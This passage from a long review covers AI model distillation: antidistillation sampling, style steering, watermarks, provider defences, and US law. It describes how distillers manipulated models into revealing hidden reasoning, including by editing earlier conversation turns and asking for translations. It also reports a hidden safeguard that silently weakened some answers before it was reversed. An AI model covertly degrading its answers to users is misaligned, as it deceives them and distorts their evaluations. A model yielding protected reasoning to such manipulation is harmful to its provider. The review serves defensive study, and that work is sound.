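ordinary sampling: *C*/√(*KT*)

shared randomness: *C*/√*T*

where *C* is a constant. The bound is larger by a factor of √*K*, or about 7 for 50 accounts. In the simplest case, 50 accounts with 1,000 requests each teach the student no more than one account with 1,000 requests. That case assumes a model that takes no prompts, such as a simple image generator. With real requests, the effect depends on how many different subjects the distiller's questions cover.

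The researchers used a large Qwen3.5 model as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as students. They tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The students did worse under the method. The teacher's accuracy did not change because each answer still came from its normal distribution, so ε is zero under the definition.

The method should help most when many accounts ask similar questions. A distiller who asks many different questions once each would collect fewer duplicates. The method is also lossless only for people who use the model alone. Two colleagues who ask it the same question from separate accounts, hoping for independent opinions, could receive the same answer and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

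### Misleading styles for suspected distillers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay alter answers only for users whom the provider already suspects. They start from the finding that students benefit greatly from a consistent style of reasoning, and try to disrupt it. They had Google's gemma-3-12b-it answer 200 problems normally and then in each of four styles:

- terse notes, written as if thinking aloud;
- a digression on an unrelated subject before the solution;
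- a wrong attempt followed by a correct one;
- dense jargon.

For each style, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activity in the styled answers and in the normal ones, then scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *v*. When a suspected distiller sends a request, the software picks a style and changes the activity *x* in some of the model's layers to

*x* + α‖*x*‖*v*

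where α sets the strength and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, so the push grows and shrinks with the activity itself. Because the style varies between requests, a distiller can't easily recognise one pattern and remove it.

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by about 9% to 11% for the student models Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and by 6% to 7% for Qwen3-8B, while the teacher's accuracy fell only a little. Digressions alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher was more accurate in that style than in the other three. The students' accuracy fell much less on multiple-choice questions.

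These losses are small, and they depend on the provider identifying the distiller. When the researchers altered half or fewer of a student model's training answers, the student did about as well as with none altered. The effect became pronounced only when they altered three-quarters. A distiller that hides much of its traffic among a reseller's ordinary customers could therefore avoid most of the loss.

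### When the distiller adapts

Libon and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the same models, using 5,231 questions from GSM8K. Simply cleaning the collected traces, with no further requests, made distillation worthwhile again at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. When the distiller could also send twice as many requests as it had questions, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest settings. With more requests and one additional input option, it almost fully recovered at all of them. Some APIs offer that option, but Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

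A larger request budget is a reasonable assumption because the method makes honest users ask more often. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, a user needs 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. A provider that allows users to retry also allows the distiller to do so. For campaigns with millions of exchanges, the additional requests would be a minor expense.

Distillers also benefit from choosing among the answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models distillation as a contest over the training value of each answer, *v*. The distiller's best strategy is to weight answers in proportion to exp(η*v*), and the provider's is to multiply each answer's probability by exp(−λ*v*), where η and λ depend on how far each side can depart from the original answers. On GSM8K and MATH, student models that gave more weight to valuable answers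 in training scored roughly 50% higher than ordinary students against the same protections.

The same analysis led to a cheaper protection. If the value of an answer is the logarithm of how much likelier the teacher is to write it than a weak proxy, the provider's best choice is

*p*(answer) ∝ *p*(answer, teacher)^(1−λ) · *p*(answer, proxy)^λ

This makes the teacher's outputs slightly more like the weak model's, so they reveal less of the knowledge that the weak model lacks. On GSM8K, generation took 1.6 times as long as normal, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. Against adaptive students, the method was nearly as protective as more compute-intensive ones.

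The evidence on rewritten data is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that students learned even less from their traces when an automatic paraphraser rewrote them first, or when the training method emphasised the most informative steps. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found that an older paraphrasing tool did not help the distiller, but rewriting the traces with a capable 14-billion-parameter language model made them easy to learn from again. Some of that recovery may have come from the rewriting model's own skill. One of Ngo and Chattopadhyay's four styles was dense jargon, much like the language that Ma and colleagues' best instruction asks for, so the strong results from trace rewriting might not hold if a capable model paraphrased the traces, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

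*DistillGuard* (2026) compares nine configurations of output-level defenses on three benchmarks and finds that most offer limited protection against even the simplest distiller.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A company that distils a competitor's model would probably continue with reinforcement learning, but nearly all tests stop before that stage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added it to a test of antidistillation sampling. The table gives each student's average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The percentages in the first column are the teacher's relative loss of accuracy.

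| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unprotected answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Protected, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Protected, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Protected, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

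For the Qwen student, the two milder protections no longer made a difference after reinforcement learning. However, there was almost no gain from distillation left to protect, because the student trained on unprotected answers finished only 0.3 points above the one that had never been distilled. On one of the harder tests, the gain was 2.5 points, and the students trained on protected answers kept nearly all of it.

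The Llama student is a better test, because distillation still gave it 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. The protection held in this test, as students trained on protected answers finished below the student that had used reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the protection may simply have made the teacher worse. Even so, the result does not support their title's claim that such protections break easily. Both students were very small, and only tests on larger ones would show which result is typical.

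### Larger students and longer tasks

Several methods rely on a proxy for the student model, so they could fail on students that differ from it, but the results are fairly encouraging. Savani and colleagues' method worked when the proxy and student came from different model families. Ma and colleagues' method also worked on students outside their set of proxies, including two that were already capable before distillation, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

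All these students had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K3 is many times larger, and its developer can filter data and run reinforcement learning on a scale no university can match. A very capable student might also detect flawed reasoning and learn less from it. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost the smallest share of its accuracy on GSM8K.

Agent tasks remain untested, although they make up much of what Anthropic says distillers collect. They would probably be harder to protect, because an agent's commands and file edits have to work, which gives the provider less freedom to alter them than it has with the explanation of a mathematical solution, which it can obscure without changing the answer. Student models also seem to learn mainly from those commands and edits. Altered traces would do little against a distiller that uses a closed model only as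 a grader.

### What honest users lose

An answer can be scored as correct even when much of its text is badly damaged. Savani and colleagues show a trace in which the teacher, asked about a painter's sales, repeats the word "fiber", refuses to help with painting charges, and then solves the problem correctly. The teacher's overall accuracy at that setting was 70.8%. At a setting with 82.0% accuracy, a similar trace was readable apart from an odd phrase or two. The usual test also prompts the model for a final answer after its trace, so a model can get credit for an answer that a reader would struggle to find.

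*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem, including traces that switch language in the middle of an English question, and proposes a method meant to keep traces fluent. Ngo and Chattopadhyay measured how often the problems occur with gemma-3-12b-it as the teacher. Their comparison includes DOGe, a 2025 method that retrains the teacher's final layer to make its outputs harder to imitate.

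| Measure | Normal model | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Changed style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 20 problems | 200 seconds | 719 seconds | 1,107 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Answers with repetition loops | – | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Answers without a final result | – | 19.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

Rewriting traces seems to reduce their quality less than other methods do. Ma and colleagues had a language model rate traces for coherence, naturalness and readability on a scale from 1 to 5. The original traces averaged 4.01, the rewritten ones 3.83, those from antidistillation sampling 2.71 and those from DOGe 2.40. But Allouah and colleagues found that trace rewriting can significantly reduce quality. A language model may also be a poor judge of readability, since it can follow technical prose that would confuse a student learning to solve an equation. People who read traces to check a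 model's work also need them to be clear.

If a provider altered answers only for suspected distillers, most users would be unaffected, but those it wrongly suspected would get worse explanations without knowing why. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure that harm.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A provider can also watermark its outputs so that it can later recognise a student model trained on them. In 2024, Sander and colleagues called such watermarks "radioactive" and showed that they can be detected in the student even if only a small part of its training data was watermarked. Diao and colleagues cite this result and antidistillation fingerprinting, a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that adjusts the teacher's choice of tokens to leave such a mark.

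Ma and colleagues used a secret association instead of a statistical pattern. In 10% of the traces, their rewriter inserted a meaningless equation linking an arbitrary trigger to an arbitrary response. The investigator later gives a suspected student the trigger and checks whether it produces the response. The table shows the share of trials in which this test and one using a watermark based on "green" tokens detected the student.

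| Student | Secret association, 5 queries | Secret association, 20 queries | Green tokens, 5 queries | Green tokens, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 39% | 88% |

The secret association caused false alarms in at most 2% of trials with models that had not been distilled. The teacher's accuracy was 91.0% with the secret association, 88.8% without a watermark, and 71.2% with green tokens. The comparison puts green tokens at some disadvantage, because 20 answers provide little text for a statistical test.

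The association also survived filtering, paraphrasing and a training method designed to remove statistical watermarks, all three of which made the student models worse at mathematics. Ma and colleagues assumed that the distiller did not know what the mark looked like, and they did not test whether it survives reinforcement learning or rewriting by a strong language model.

A watermark doesn't weaken the student model, so it protects a provider only if the prospect of being caught deters the distiller. If the student is open-weight, the provider usually can't test it for the watermark until the weights are public, and the provider can't recall them even if the test proves distillation.

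## Protections in use at model providers: results, costs and gaps

Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to extract in the autumn of 2026, according to their own measurements. The effect on distillation is less clear, because a student model can still learn a good deal from the output customers see, and a distiller who loses access to one teacher model can often switch to another.

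### How distillers reach hidden reasoning

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped showing customers their models' full reasoning traces. OpenAI now shows a summary instead. Before Google stopped, the 2025 paper *s1* collected 59,000 traces from Gemini.

A hidden trace still has to remain part of the conversation, because a model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning and the customer's software sends the whole history back with each new request. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page for developers, Claude's reasoning is therefore sent in encrypted "thinking blocks", which customers store and return but cannot read. Claude can read them, and a distiller who edited the earlier part of a conversation could get Claude to print their contents. In August 2026, researchers showed that they could recover encrypted reasoning from commercial models.

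OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes the same problem in practice, in an operation that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into revealing protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, counted whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, which denied in July that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation.

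Users made fewer than four requests each on average, so a per-account rate limit would have stopped little of this traffic. To stop it, a provider has to recognise the individual requests or work out that the accounts are connected.

### Anthropic's three layers

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on finding and banning distillers' accounts. It had built classifiers (programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic) and tightened verification for the educational, security research and start-up programmes that distillers most often exploited. But whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller networks replaced it. The company was still developing changes to its models and API that would make their outputs less useful to distillers.

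Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes the defenses the company has added since. The Chinese financial journalist 许 (2026) divides the system into three layers in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

**Restricted access to reasoning.** With preserved thinking, Anthropic's API checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Developers can choose to have the block dropped instead, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. This prevents people from editing a conversation until Claude reveals what is in the block.

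Anthropic introduced the rule in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because new accounts had the highest concentration of abuse. The rule covers every account on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can read a block. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, which matters because an older model with weaker safeguards may be easier to manipulate. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. A banned distiller therefore can't simply move its stored conversations to a new account.

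**A two-stage classifier** looks for requests meant to extract reasoning and blocks them. According to 许, it has caught several new kinds of attempt, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Two stages make such a low rate easier to reach. If a quick first check wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests, and a more careful second check wrongly confirmed 5% of those, the system would block 0.1% of legitimate requests.

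**Usage limits and charges.** Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Previously, distillers paid nothing for blocked attempts.

Anthropic still bans accounts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the company has shut down tens of thousands linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began.

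### What the 90 to 99% fall measures

Anthropic says early evidence suggests a fall of around 90% to 99% in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a republished Reuters article. The figure doesn't cover final answers, code, tool commands or grades, so a distiller could collect as many of those as before without affecting it.

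The number is also Anthropic's own estimate of extraction on its own platform, and it leaves out any extraction that Anthropic didn't notice. Suppose distillers had been extracting 125 units of reasoning a month, of which Anthropic saw 100. If the 100 fell to between 1 and 10 while the unseen 25 continued, total extraction would have fallen by 72% to 79%. The true fall could also be larger than the reported one if Anthropic has become better at spotting extraction and now counts attempts it would once have missed.

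Even a very large fall in the number of reasoning traces a distiller obtains can leave enough to train on. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If one in ten had yielded a reasoning trace, a 90% cut would have left about 1.5 million traces, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. A 99% cut would have left 151,000, more than twice as many as the *s1* team collected before choosing its best thousand. The same cut would do much more harm to a smaller campaign, and any distiller would have fewer traces to choose from each time a new Claude model came out.

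Some of the fall may be due to distillers moving to another company's models. That would be a success for Anthropic, but it would do less to slow the spread of capabilities.

Radar Digital reports that Anthropic also acknowledges it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and doesn't know how long the results will last. Distillers had only a few weeks to adapt between the introduction of preserved thinking and the October announcement.

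### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes similar protections. The company trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and runs classifiers on both requests and answers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that the output classifiers also scan the text a model passes to outside tools, where its reasoning might otherwise leak. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and stops older models with weaker protection from reading newer models' reasoning. It also acts against whole groups of linked accounts, affecting thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

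Anthropic estimated extraction by real distillers, whereas OpenAI measured its progress by attacking its own models. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, which adapted to the responses they got and had only the information an outside customer would have. The table shows their average success rate, as reported by 日本時事新聞.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its launch protections | GPT-6.2 Astra |
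|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each attempt were independent, an attacker trying to extract GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning about an earlier question would need 500 attempts per success, compared with about two for its predecessor. For reasoning about the current question, the number would rise from about 4 to 111. Extraction would therefore take much more effort, especially if the provider bans accounts along the way. But these figures are averages over many attacks. One attack may work much more often than the average, and a determined distiller would look for it and reuse it.

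The two models differ in more than their protections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the protections' effect. OpenAI has started applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would be more informative.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results complement each other. OpenAI knows exactly how many attacks it ran, but real distillers may be more inventive than its six attackers. Anthropic's figure is based on real distillers, but only those it can detect. Google appears to have published no comparable results.

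### How much students learn from summaries

Both companies tested how much performance a student model loses when the full trace is hidden. Anthropic trained students on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to 许, a student trained on full traces solved 80.4% of the problems, and one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%.

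The difference of 8.6 percentage points, or 43 problems, is large enough that chance in the selection of problems is unlikely to explain it. The student with summaries failed 44% more often. But these two scores don't show how much of distillation's benefit the summaries preserved, because that depends on what the student could do before training. If *b* is its score at that point, the share of the gain that survives is

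(71.8 − *b*) / (80.4 − *b*)

The starting scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.4 points | 51.8 points | 86% |
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

The student still got most of the benefit without the full traces if it began as a weak programmer, but the summaries may have added very little if it was already good. Companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba start with strong models, so the lower rows are probably closer to their situation, although their models would also gain different amounts from the same traces.

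OpenAI's experiment concerned hacking skill, which is more directly relevant to misuse. An Astra-class teacher model worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers see and the other on the full reasoning, and gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. One of the two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The scores are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens.

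| Test | Stage | Student with summaries | Student with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the full reasoning helped on both tests. Training on summaries alone added at most 1.5 points on SEC-bench Pro, since the student scored only 1.5% afterwards. OpenAI concludes that protecting the full reasoning limits the transfer of capability, and its results support that at this allowance.

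The same results also show that a developer can improve a student substantially without the full reasoning. A light round of reinforcement learning raised the score of the student with summaries by 12.3 points on ExploitBench and 29.1 points on SEC-bench Pro. The ExploitBench gain was about twice the 6.4-point advantage from full reasoning before that stage. The student with summaries therefore finished well above the level the student with full reasoning had reached before reinforcement learning.

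Javaheri and colleagues warn that a protection can look stronger straight after distillation than after further training, as it did on SEC-bench Pro. Further training narrowed the gap between the students from 11.8 to 7.8 points on that benchmark, but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench. The ranking also depends on how long the students may reason. When limited to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on long traces scored 13.6%, possibly because training on long traces teaches a student to reason at length, so it does badly when it has to stop early. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

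### Learning from actions alone

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) reports the starting scores needed to measure how much a student gains from training without any hidden reasoning. The researchers trained students on a teacher's actions, such as its tool commands, and left the space for reasoning empty. A second term in the training loss penalised the student for drifting from its original behaviour on text it had written itself. When the researchers let the student reason again after training, it reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher.

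Training on only the actions of an open teacher model raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, from 7% to 18%, and the larger Qwen3-32B's from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's rate to 35%. When the teacher was instead OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Luna, training on only its visible outputs and the summaries its API returns raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld to 48% and its score on SWE-bench Verified from 3% to 28%.

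The experiment shows that agent skills can be distilled without the teacher's hidden reasoning, as earlier experiments on tool use had suggested. It doesn't show how much more the student would have learned from Luna's full reasoning. The score of 28% is far below what Anthropic's students reached, and a model with 4 billion parameters poses no security threat.

Providers could stop returning summaries too. In the test with the open teacher, summaries accounted for 17 of the smaller student's 28-point gain, so withholding them might remove more than half the benefit. The actions are harder to withhold because customers need the commands and code to use the agent.

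### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic has also tried changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that altered and weakened some responses without telling the user. After researchers and competitors objected, the company apologised and said it would instead visibly switch such queries to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). Fable already handled some high-risk biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests this way.

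AI Brief describes the hidden safeguard as a response to suspected distillation. It may instead have been a separate limit on AI development work, while requests suspected of distillation visibly fell back to Opus 4.8 from the start. If so, the reversal extended the visible fallback to AI development requests, and Anthropic never secretly weakened answers because it suspected distillation.

The critics argued that an undisclosed change could distort evaluations and disrupt legitimate development work. An evaluator who unknowingly triggered the safeguard would publish a score that was too low. A developer might spend days looking for a fault in their own software when Anthropic had deliberately made the answers worse. Researchers who study how models learn would be especially likely to trigger the safeguard, because their requests can closely resemble a distiller's.

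Anthropic justified secrecy by arguing that invisible safeguards were easier to target narrowly. This is plausible, because someone who can't tell when a safeguard has been triggered can't easily learn to avoid it, so the provider needs less of a safety margin. A distiller would also have to check every answer before training on it. With a visible fallback, the distiller knows which requests triggered the safeguard and can discard those answers or reword the questions.

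The fallback model is still a good teacher, and Anthropic used the same one in its own experiment. A suspected distiller who gets the fallback model's answers loses whatever Fable could have added, which might matter a lot for the hardest tasks but very little for ordinary programming.

### What the protections cost

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At Fable 5's launch prices, one trillion tokens would cost a customer $10 million if all were input and $50 million if all were output. Anthropic probably lost less than this per trillion, since much of the traffic went to cheaper models and it saved the cost of running them. 许 reports that the company concedes industry incentives often favour doing nothing, because protection is expensive and distillers are paying customers. The provider also bears the whole cost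 of its protections, while other companies and the public share the benefits.

Honest developers have had to change their software. Many agents rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, most often by replacing old messages with a summary so that a long task fits within the model's limits. Others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. These edits now cause errors on the Claude models where preserved thinking applies, unless the developer updates the software or lets the API drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for, and recommends doing so only as a stopgap.

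OpenAI's customers face the same problem. If their software edits an earlier message, the model loses its later reasoning and has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes produces a worse answer. Both companies now offer tools for shortening conversations safely. Developers who use them avoid most of these problems but become more dependent on one provider.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request adds up over a long task. If errors were independent, a legitimate agent session of 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. Errors probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so most customers would see fewer wrongful blocks than this estimate implies, and a few would see many more.

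The share of blocked requests that come from distillers is also uncertain. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90% of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of all blocked requests would come from honest customers, who would have to pay for them. If one request in 100 were an extraction attempt, honest customers would account for only about a tenth of blocked requests. Anthropic's charging rule is therefore easier to defend for accounts that already look suspicious than for the whole customer base. OpenAI's November document gives no false-positive rate, according to 日本時事新聞, so its customers can't make this calculation.

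O'Shei makes a different objection, that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. He writes that a model's reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what it is doing, but often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A customer who can't read it may notice the problem only after the agent has deleted something important.

Giving customers summaries instead of full traces reduces safety, because a summary may leave out the sentence that would have alerted someone. This mainly affects customers who supervise their own agents, since the provider can still read the full traces. Customers can check an agent's actions before allowing them, though that gives less warning. A provider could give full traces to customers whose identity it has verified, but those accounts would then become valuable to distillers.

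### Other teachers

Anthropic acknowledges that distillers who find Claude too well protected may turn to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu allegedly did this when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Anthropic urges other developers, cloud platforms and resellers to build their own protections.

A distiller's loss, like a misuser's, is limited by the best alternative model still available. Suppose a developer's model would score 70 without any teacher, 77 with the best unprotected teacher and 80 with Claude. Perfect protection of Claude would remove only 3 of the 10 points gained by distilling from it. The loss would be larger if every leading provider were equally well protected, but one lax provider or reseller could undo much of the increase.

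Closed providers' protections are also limited because developers can distil open-weight models instead. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its full traces and token probabilities, with none of the obstacles that closed providers have built. The best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind the best public closed models.

Distilling from open-weight models is most useful to developers who are behind. Moonshot can't learn much from a weaker open model when its own is already the best available. Protecting closed models from distillation could therefore slow the leading open-weight developer, even if it does little to slow the companies behind it. The leading open-weight model also matters most to how much the safeguards on other open-weight models can achieve, because it is usually the best alternative for a misuser whom those safeguards block.

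Providers cannot control outputs that are already public, such as the thousand Gemini traces from *s1* and the ChatGPT conversations that users have posted, or the transcripts that resellers have saved and sold. Tying thinking blocks to an account makes the encrypted part of these transcripts less useful, but the visible answers remain usable. These collections become less useful as models improve, because a new student model can learn less from a 2024 or 2025 teacher than from a current one. They remain useful for any skill at which the older model was already good enough.

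## Contracts, copyright and sanctions as limits on training on outputs

American law gives providers a reasonable case against distillers who use false accounts, but a weak one against people who get the outputs in other ways. By mid-October 2026, the US government had not restricted exports to any company because of distillation. The main proposals in Congress would mostly apply after a student model's weights are public, and none would require the model to have safeguards.

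### What a provider could claim in court

A provider's terms of service are a contract with its customers. The terms that matter for distillation are bans, such as OpenAI's, on using outputs to train other models, and limits on where customers may be located, such as Anthropic's exclusion of China. If a customer breaks these terms, the provider can close the account and, in principle, sue for its losses.

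A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who collects ChatGPT conversations from the web may not have agreed to anything with OpenAI. A company that buys saved transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may not have a contract with Anthropic either. The reseller may have broken the provider's terms, but the provider would have to find the reseller, win a case and collect damages, possibly in China.

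Copyright does not depend on an agreement, so it could apply to anyone who trains on a model's outputs, but it probably doesn't protect most of those outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that American copyright law requires a human author, and an answer that Claude writes to an automated prompt has no obvious human author. Copyright also protects the wording of a text rather than the methods it describes, and student models seem to benefit mainly from the teacher model's methods.

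For a trade secret claim, a provider would have to show that the information was secret, that it was valuable because it was secret, and that the provider took reasonable steps to protect it. The provider would also have to show that the distiller obtained it by improper means, such as misrepresentation. Reverse engineering is lawful, and a distiller could argue that learning from a product's answers is a form of it. Ordinary answers fit this law badly because every paying customer receives them. Encrypted reasoning traces fit it better because providers work hard to hide them and distillers have to trick the model into revealing them. Just Security calls whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets a novel legal question.

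The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use part of a system do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who trains a model on answers obtained through a genuine account has therefore probably broken only the contract. A distiller who gives a false identity to get around a ban is easier to charge. Just Security thinks the Act may fit distillation campaigns better than trade secret law, but expects indictments of people in China to be hard to enforce. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), an American think tank, thinks both the Act and trade secret law are probably inadequate against large, state-affiliated campaigns.

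A provider that won in court might still be too late to stop the model from spreading. A judge can order the developer to pay damages or stop distributing the model, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The White House memo and shared defences

Kratsios made his general accusation against China in an April White House memo, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo commits the administration to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices. The administration also promises to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The Next Web notes that the memo is a non-binding policy statement and that no sanctions came with it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research group IAPS, asks for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy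 on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

Kratsios wrote that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reports. He also warned that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Distillers often don't need to do this, because distillation passes few refusals on to the student model.

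Sharing information between providers could help before a student model is trained, because a distiller banned by one provider can move to another. But Just Security reports that companies have shared little, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

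The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October 2026, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. The guidance might help smaller providers that cannot afford their own research on protections, but a provider or reseller that profits from distillers' traffic could ignore it.

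### H.R. 8283

The most developed proposal against distillers is a U.S. House bill, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved it 43–0 (The Lobby, 2026). It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged its passage. Congress could also add it to the annual defence bill.

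The version introduced in April defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

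Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Anthropic relied on similar signs when it attributed traffic to MiniMax. Training that the model's owner has authorised does not count as an attack.

The State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or sold fraudulent access, and would publish a list of attackers. Within 210 days of the law taking effect, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to restrict exports to the entities the law covers. The president could also choose to freeze attackers' assets.

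This timetable is slow compared with the pace of open-weight releases. If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due on 30 June and the vote on 30 July. A developer could collect outputs, train on them and publish the weights before the vote. The April text also appears to limit the vote to attacks after the assessment is complete, leaving about a month of activity to consider. The power to freeze assets covers earlier attacks too.

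Capability could still reach open weights in ways the bill does not cover. The definition refers to querying, so it may not apply to a company that buys another customer's transcripts. It also protects only closed models, so developers could freely distil Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American developer could distil Claude against Anthropic's terms and publish the weights without facing the bill's penalties, which apply only to foreign entities.

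The bill doesn't distinguish between student models with and without safeguards either. A developer that keeps its distilled model behind filters on its own servers would face the same penalties as one that publishes the weights without safeguards.

### The Entity List

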